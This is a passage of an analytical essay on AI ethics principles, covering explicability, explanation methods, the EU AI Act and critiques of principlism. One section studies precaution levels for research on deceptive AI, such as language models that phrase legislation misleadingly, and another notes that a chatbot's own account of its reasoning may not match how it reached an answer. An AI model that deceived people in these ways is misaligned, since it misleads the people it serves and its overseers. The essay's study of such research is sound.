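Many people who want AI to be explicable still deny that explicability is a principle. Frank Ursin, Cristian Timmermann and Florian Steger, writing about radiology in 2022, derived it from the other four principles, which would mean that a fifth adds nothing. Doctors must explain their reasoning to prevent harm and to obtain informed consent, and patients need explanations to appeal against unfair treatment.

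Other critics argue that explicability does not fit the definition of a principle. "Do no harm" is a basic norm, whereas explicability is something people may need to know whether they are following it. These critics apply the same reasoning to apparent conflicts between explicability and accuracy. Suppose a hospital must choose between an opaque diagnostic system and a less accurate one that doctors can understand. On this view, beneficence conflicts with one of the other medical principles rather than with explicability, because the reason to worry about the opaque system is that it might hide harm or bias, or prevent informed consent.

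Michele Loi, Christoph Heitz and Markus Christen compared twenty codes of ethics in 2020 and proposed replacing explicability with three separate principles, control, transparency and accountability. The examples of the lender and the hospital at the start of this section support separating at least transparency and accountability, because a single heading can hide that a system has only one of them.

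Defenders of the fifth principle reply that a principle need not be basic. The medical principles are only mid-level, and explicability qualifies on the same grounds, since any plausible moral theory will condemn a professional who recklessly uses a tool she knows she can't understand. An enabling principle also has a precedent in the "mutuality principle" that Joseph DeMarco proposed adding to the four medical principles in 2005. It requires people to look for ways to make basic moral values support each other before sacrificing one to another. DeMarco argued that it can't be derived from the other principles because it is about them.

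This reply shows that an enabling norm can count as a principle, but not that AI ethics needs this one, because explicability can still be derived from the other four. If a doctor must avoid harm, and can avoid it only by understanding her tools, then she must try to understand them. Listing explicability separately also risks double counting. A patient's interest in knowing why a model sent him home might be weighed once under autonomy and again under explicability. The best argument for listing it separately is practical, since a developer who reads "do no harm" may not think about explanations until it is too late to provide them.

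### Are doctors any more explicable?

Doctors often rely on hunches and can be wrong about why they made a decision, so if explicability is a principle of medical ethics, much of ordinary medicine might seem to violate it. But applying the principle only to AI looks like a double standard.

Defenders answer that people can often explain a doctor's decision even when the doctor can't. Doctors absorb the norms of their profession through training, and an outsider can study those norms to find the reasons behind a decision. They argue that an AI system has no comparable social background.

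The difference seems smaller than that. The pneumonia model's error also had a social explanation, namely the hospital's practice of sending asthma patients to intensive care. And a profession's norms explain what doctors usually do, but may not explain why one doctor sent one patient home. A better reason for treating AI differently is that colleagues can question a doctor and recognise a poor answer, while a hospital may run the same faulty model on thousands of patients before anyone questions it.

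### What current methods can explain

LIME, one of the best-known methods for explaining individual outputs of opaque models, builds a simple substitute model that imitates the opaque one near a single case. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME might show that his income and debts counted most. Babic and colleagues compare the substitute model to a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The line fits the curve well only near that point, so another applicant, Stacey, would get a different substitute model and a different explanation.

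SHAP, the other leading method, uses a technique from game theory for dividing credit. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice orders first, her ride costs 10 dollars and Bob adds 10. If Bob orders first, his ride costs 15 dollars and Alice adds 5. Averaged over the two cases, Alice's share is 7.50 dollars and Bob's is 12.50. SHAP treats the model's inputs like the passengers and estimates how much each contributed to the output.

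Neither method reveals the model's internal workings. A Canadian bill would have required the "principal factors" behind an output, but Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet supply these for large language models. A chatbot's own account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. Buijsman is more hopeful about work at Anthropic that isolates parts of a language model that cause particular behaviour. Researchers can alter what the model does by changing those parts, though not always in the way they intended. This partly answers "how does it work?" but falls well short of giving the full reasons for a particular decision.

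### Explanation or justification?

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) grants that explanations of this kind can help scientists but denies that they have any ethical value. If a model that detects skin cancer relies on an unexpected feature of moles, for example, researchers can test whether that feature matters. But he argues that doctors who can check an output, as they can with a biopsy, do not need to know how the model reached it. When nobody can check the output, as with a claim that someone is the best candidate for a job, an explanation from LIME or SHAP only adds a second opaque process to the first. Robbins compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody but the translator can read.

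His argument about checking covers only the skin cancer model's positive results. Doctors will do a biopsy if the model classifies a mole as cancerous, but probably not if it classifies the mole as harmless. The pneumonia model has the same problem, because the hospital discovers a mistaken discharge only when the patient gets worse. An imperfect explanation that mentioned asthma would have ethical value there, since it would give a doctor a reason to reconsider.

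Babic and colleagues would give up on explaining opaque models and ask for justifications instead. They distinguish motivating reasons, which actually lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal court in the United States examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the judge. Likewise, they argue, people can trust a reliable AI system whose results they can justify, even if they can't explain the system.

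They apply this to a waiting list for kidneys. Suppose an algorithm puts fifty older white patients in poor health ahead of fifty younger Black patients in good health. That ranking is very hard to justify, and we can see this from the results without knowing how the algorithm works. Justification is therefore the better test here. A transparent algorithm could produce the same ranking, and understanding the algorithm would not make the ranking fair.

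Justification works less well when people are wrong about the facts. Before anyone noticed the asthma pattern, a hospital could have sincerely justified using the pneumonia model by saying that it sent home the patients least likely to die and kept beds for the sickest. The model would also have looked reliable on past records. A series of justifications can also mislead, even if each one is reasonable. An employer might reject women with less than five years' experience and men with less than three. Each rejection letter would give a defensible reason, but the discrimination would show up only when someone compared the letters.

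Justifiability can therefore replace explanation only if someone also audits the results across many cases and investigates how the training data came about. Those checks provide much of what Floridi and Cowls wanted from accountability without requiring anyone to understand the model's inner workings.

### The right to explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU AI Act turns part of the explicability principle into a legal right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system must give the explanation, even if an employee made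 the final decision.

The right in Article 86 covers high-risk uses that the Act lists in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and migration, but not critical infrastructure. It does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where EU law already provides the same right. It also does not cover most diagnostic software, because that software is high-risk under a separate part of the Act that deals with regulated products such as medical devices.

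Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But its scope depends on which systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on those systems, which makes it less certain when people can rely on the right in practice.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act is closer to Robbins's position than to a general principle of explicability, because it requires an explanation of the decision and the AI's part in it, not of the model's inner workings. But the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, which would probably cover the cardiac arrest tool that Robbins thought could do no harm.

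## Whether principles can guide AI development

### The dispute in medicine

Critics doubted that the four principles of medical ethics could guide anyone long before AI ethics borrowed them. In 1990 the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that the principles are at best checklists of issues worth remembering, and at worst confuse moral reasoning. In a passage quoted in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, they call the principles "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters". One of their complaints was that each principle comes from a different moral theory. As *Compassionate Principlism* summarises it, beneficence comes from the utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill, autonomy from Kant, justice from John Rawls, and non-maleficence from Mill's and Gert's own work on harm. A doctor who faces a conflict between two principles must therefore choose between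 two theories, and principlism offers no further theory for making that choice.

The main reply relies on specification, an idea Henry Richardson developed in a 1990 article and David DeGrazia built into a "specified principlism" in 1992. On this view, people narrow their norms until the conflict disappears, rather than deducing what to do from a principle. They justify the narrower norms by how well these fit with their other beliefs. Beauchamp and Childress added specification to later editions of their textbook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have generally responded to critics by incorporating their points, though Gert remained unconvinced.

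Suppose an insurer will pay for a scan only if the doctor exaggerates the patient's symptoms. The norm "put the patient's interests first" favours exaggerating, but "do not deceive" forbids it. One doctor resolves the conflict by narrowing the first norm to "put the patient's interests first by honest means". But another doctor could narrow the second norm to "do not deceive anyone who is entitled to the truth", decide that the insurer isn't entitled to it, and exaggerate. Both have specified their norms, and both sets of norms might be coherent.

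So specification does give guidance, but Clouser and Gert were right that some of the deciding values come from outside the principles. This is manageable in medicine because the second doctor's decision isn't final. Falsifying medical records is also subject to hospital policy, insurance law and review by a licensing board.

### Mittelstadt's four differences

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks that AI development has too little of this surrounding structure. The argument of Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, has four premises and a conclusion:

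1. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients fiduciary duties, which are duties to put a client's interests first. Most AI developers work for companies whose fiduciary duties are to shareholders.
2. Medicine has a long professional history, and doctors have revised their norms after failures. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does.
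3. Medicine has proven methods of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and codes that doctors have tested and revised. Researchers have tried the equivalents for AI mostly in universities.
4. Medicine has malpractice law and licensing. A professional association can expel a software engineer, but the engineer can usually go on working.
5. Therefore, principles may have less success in AI development than they had in medicine.

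Mittelstadt's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that these four features made principles work in medicine, which he does little to demonstrate. Medicine has all four at once, so it is hard to tell from its history which of them mattered.

The first premise also compares AI developers with doctors, but developers seem more like drug companies, which also make products for people they never meet and answer to shareholders. Mittelstadt acknowledges that private companies develop many therapies, but replies that strict regulation stops the pursuit of profit from overriding patients' well-being. That reply is fair, but it credits regulation with the protection he had attributed to common aims. If regulation can provide that protection for drugs, it might do so for AI, and the argument then depends mostly on the fourth premise.

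### What agreement on "fairness" hides

Mittelstadt's second argument doesn't depend on the comparison with medicine. Terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which reasonable people interpret differently because of their wider political and moral beliefs. Everyone can therefore sign a statement that AI should be fair, and their disagreement appears only when someone has to build a system.

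Two groups of developers can both sincerely say they follow the principle of justice, yet build recruitment software that chooses different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that correctly identifies every qualified applicant will choose 50 men and 30 women. That is fair if fairness means treating equally qualified people alike. If it means choosing men and women at the same rate, the tool should choose 40 of each, which means turning down 10 qualified men and hiring 10 unqualified women. Someone who thinks past discrimination explains the gap in qualifications may consider this an acceptable trade-off.

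Mittelstadt concludes that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the rules people derive from it. Each step from principle to rule involves a new choice that needs its own defence. The company that chose 40 of each can't defend that choice by citing the 68 documents in which Jobin and colleagues found justice and fairness.

This seems right, and it applies to medicine as well. But medicine, unlike AI development, has ways of settling on one interpretation for the time being. Mittelstadt himself notes that doctors rarely cite high-level principles at the bedside, where they rely mostly on institutional policies and precedents.

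### Do codes of ethics change behaviour?

Mittelstadt cites two studies on whether written codes have any effect. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, one of the largest associations of computing professionals, and observed no effect on their answers compared with a control group.

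Mittelstadt takes the study to show that the code has little effect on day-to-day decisions. That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which recorded answers to hypothetical cases after a single reminder of the code. The study is good evidence against giving developers a code with no follow-up, but weak evidence about a workplace where managers refer to the code every week and use it to decide promotions.

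The other study, a 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, combined more than thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work. According to Mittelstadt, it found that simply having a code had no discernible effect, and that codes helped only when organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. The analysis relies largely on correlations, so some companies that enforce their codes may behave better for other reasons. It also covers organisations in general, not AI laboratories.

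Mittelstadt doesn't want AI ethics to abandon principles. He makes five proposals:

- People who launch sets of principles should say how these are supposed to have an effect, and support them with binding accountability, documentation and independent audits.
- Researchers should study real commercial systems case by case, so that precedents accumulate. Companies would have to let them in.
- Governments should consider licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police.
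- AI ethics should examine companies and their business models as well as individual developers.
- Everyone involved should treat ethics as a continuing process and stop looking for technical fixes to old moral disagreements.

### What the EU AI Act changed

In 2019 Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach could count as successful if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a unified framework, but it creates no fiduciary duties. It regulates AI much as the EU regulates machinery or toys, by putting duties on the companies that make and use AI systems, and it does not create a licensed profession.

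The most demanding duties concern high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. Their makers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep documentation and logs, explain the system's capabilities and limits to the organisations that use it, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is adequately accurate and secure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but shortly before the deadline the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

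| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation | February 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright policies and summaries of training data for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 |
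| Ban on systems that generate intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 |

Mittelstadt's fourth premise is therefore out of date for part of the field. A company that uses a banned practice in the EU risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The makers of the most advanced models must also address risks including loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In 2019, the EU's expert group reduced its section on that kind of risk to a footnote.

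For high-risk systems the premise still largely holds, apart from what older laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety already require. A large gap will remain even after December 2027, because a recruitment tool that goes on sale before then is exempt from the new rules until its maker significantly changes the design. The maker can keep selling copies in the meantime. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation doesn't change when the right to explanation starts, but that right covers only listed high-risk systems. Since the rules for classifying them now start in December 2027, the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

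In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) disagrees that the answer is to apply the rules sooner, objecting that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gave the EU more time.

In Recital 27 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, EU legislators call the 2019 guidelines' seven requirements "non-binding ethical principles" and leave out the four principles behind them. They ask developers to apply the requirements "when possible" and to use them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

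### Aims, norms and methods in late 2026

The first premise has changed least. The Act limits what companies may do for their shareholders, but it doesn't require them to put users first.

The law has both strengthened and weakened professional norms in AI. The Act originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Since the Digital Omnibus, companies need only take measures to support staff in learning about AI, and needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Hospitals, by contrast, are expected to ensure that their surgeons are adequately trained.

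The new ban on intimate images looks more like how medicine acquired its norms. Just as the Tuskegee study led to the Belmont Report, the spread of "nudification" apps led legislators to write a specific prohibition, citing human dignity and personal autonomy among their reasons. Turning those values into a rule took many further decisions. The ban covers realistic images but not cartoonish ones, and it allows for medical imaging. A developer who didn't intend a system to produce such images breaches the ban only if the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Nobody could have deduced these details from "respect human dignity", which supports Mittelstadt's point about justification. But they also show that people can write a precise rule despite contested concepts, once they agree about a particular harm.

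Methods remain a serious weakness. Under the Act, a company that follows officially recognised technical standards is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements, so much of the detail will be set in those standards. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. More than seven years after the guidelines, companies still have no official standard specifying how much human oversight is enough.

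### Rules for research on deceptive AI

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) attempts this kind of specification with Floridi and Cowls' own list. The AI Act bans some deceptive AI systems but exempts research on them. To fill that gap, the paper proposes four levels of precaution, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

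An evaluator scores each project from 1 to 4 on how many of the five principles the research could violate if someone misused it, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall on vulnerable people. The highest score sets the level, so a low average can't hide one serious danger. An AI that bluffs at Liar's Poker scores 1 on everything and needs only ordinary research practices. A study of language models that phrase legislation misleadingly without stating anything false reaches level 4, which calls for notifying regulators and getting an outside security audit.

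The principles make a practical difference in at least one of the eight test cases. A study by Betley and colleagues scores no more than 2 on severity, reversibility, scale and vulnerability, but 3 on the number of principles at stake. That one score moves it from level 2 to level 3. Researchers at level 2 must restrict access to their code and limit what they publish. At level 3 they must also develop ways to detect and counter the deception, set thresholds for shutting the system down automatically, and get an external review.

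So the five principles can guide AI research, at least on paper, but they guide it less than it first appears. Only one of the five questions mentions them, and the other four would suit research on viruses just as well. Counting principles is also a crude measure, because the same deception can be counted twice, against autonomy and against explicability, and in the Betley case one point decided the level.

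Starace and colleagues write that their system "inherits the justification that framework has already earned". Mittelstadt rejects this inference. Agreement that autonomy matters can't show that three threatened principles should trigger an external review and two should not. Starace and colleagues do defend some of their choices separately, such as letting the highest score decide. They also admit that two of them relied on the same criterion when scoring borderline cases, though it was not in the framework. One called it "transferability" and the other "probability of real-world harm". They have since added it as a tie-breaker. Specification is supposed to work this way, with cases correcting the rules, but agreement between two co-authors is an easy test. A better test would give the same projects to evaluators who had no part in designing the levels.

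### Principles as professional culture

In a 2022 reply, Elizabeth Seger argued that Mittelstadt and other critics overlook how principles, besides being a starting point for rules, shape what members of a profession notice and what they are ashamed of. Two doctors can both comply with the rule on informed consent, but one who believes in autonomy will make sure the patient understands the operation, while one who thinks "doctor knows best" will just get the signature. Seger thinks principles could similarly change AI developers, who work in a culture that prizes speed and scale, and that regulation would work better if they did. She wants principles alongside binding rules.

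The ACM experiment doesn't refute Seger's argument, because nobody expects one reminder to change a culture. The meta-analysis gives the argument some support, since it found that codes helped where they were part of an organisation's culture. But it also found that enforcement mattered, and Seger's argument rests mainly on medicine, where principles came alongside new laws and ethics committees.

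The timing of changes in medicine is also a problem for her argument. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a survey that Dennis Novack and colleagues published in 1979, 97 percent preferred to tell them. The professional culture had therefore already changed by the year the Belmont Report and the first edition of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* came out. The principles can't have produced most of that change, though they may have helped to preserve the new attitude and teach it to students.

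Better evidence would come from AI companies. A large company could train some teams in the principles a year before others, under the same rules and penalties, and count how often engineers in each group report problems, delay a release or drop a feature. If the trained teams did these things no more often, Seger's argument would be in doubt. Surveys asking developers whether they value fairness would not be enough, because nearly all would say they do.

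### A framework for making laws

Floridi and Cowls present their five principles as a framework within which governments and industries can develop laws, technical standards and best practices for particular sectors. Mittelstadt's article is titled "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI", but Floridi and Cowls did not claim that they could. His case against self-regulation hardly applies to their position, because they call for much of what he says is missing.

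His point about contested concepts is a bigger problem for them. A framework for lawmaking should help lawmakers choose between laws, but a principle of justice that fits both versions of the recruitment tool gives no reason to prefer either. Lawmakers can still use the framework to identify which subjects a law should cover. For example, a law on recruitment software would be incomplete if it ignored discrimination.

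The subjects the framework covers match those of the EU's AI Act fairly well. Non-maleficence corresponds to the rules on safety and security, autonomy to human oversight and the ban on manipulation, justice to the checks for bias, and explicability to the transparency and documentation duties. Beneficence has the weakest counterpart, since the Act leaves environmental sustainability mostly to voluntary codes. This match is not evidence that the framework influenced the Act, because EU legislators already had long experience of product safety, data protection and discrimination law, and would probably have covered most of these subjects without the five principles. The right to explanation is the most likely exception, although EU data protection law already entitled people to some information about the logic of automated decisions.
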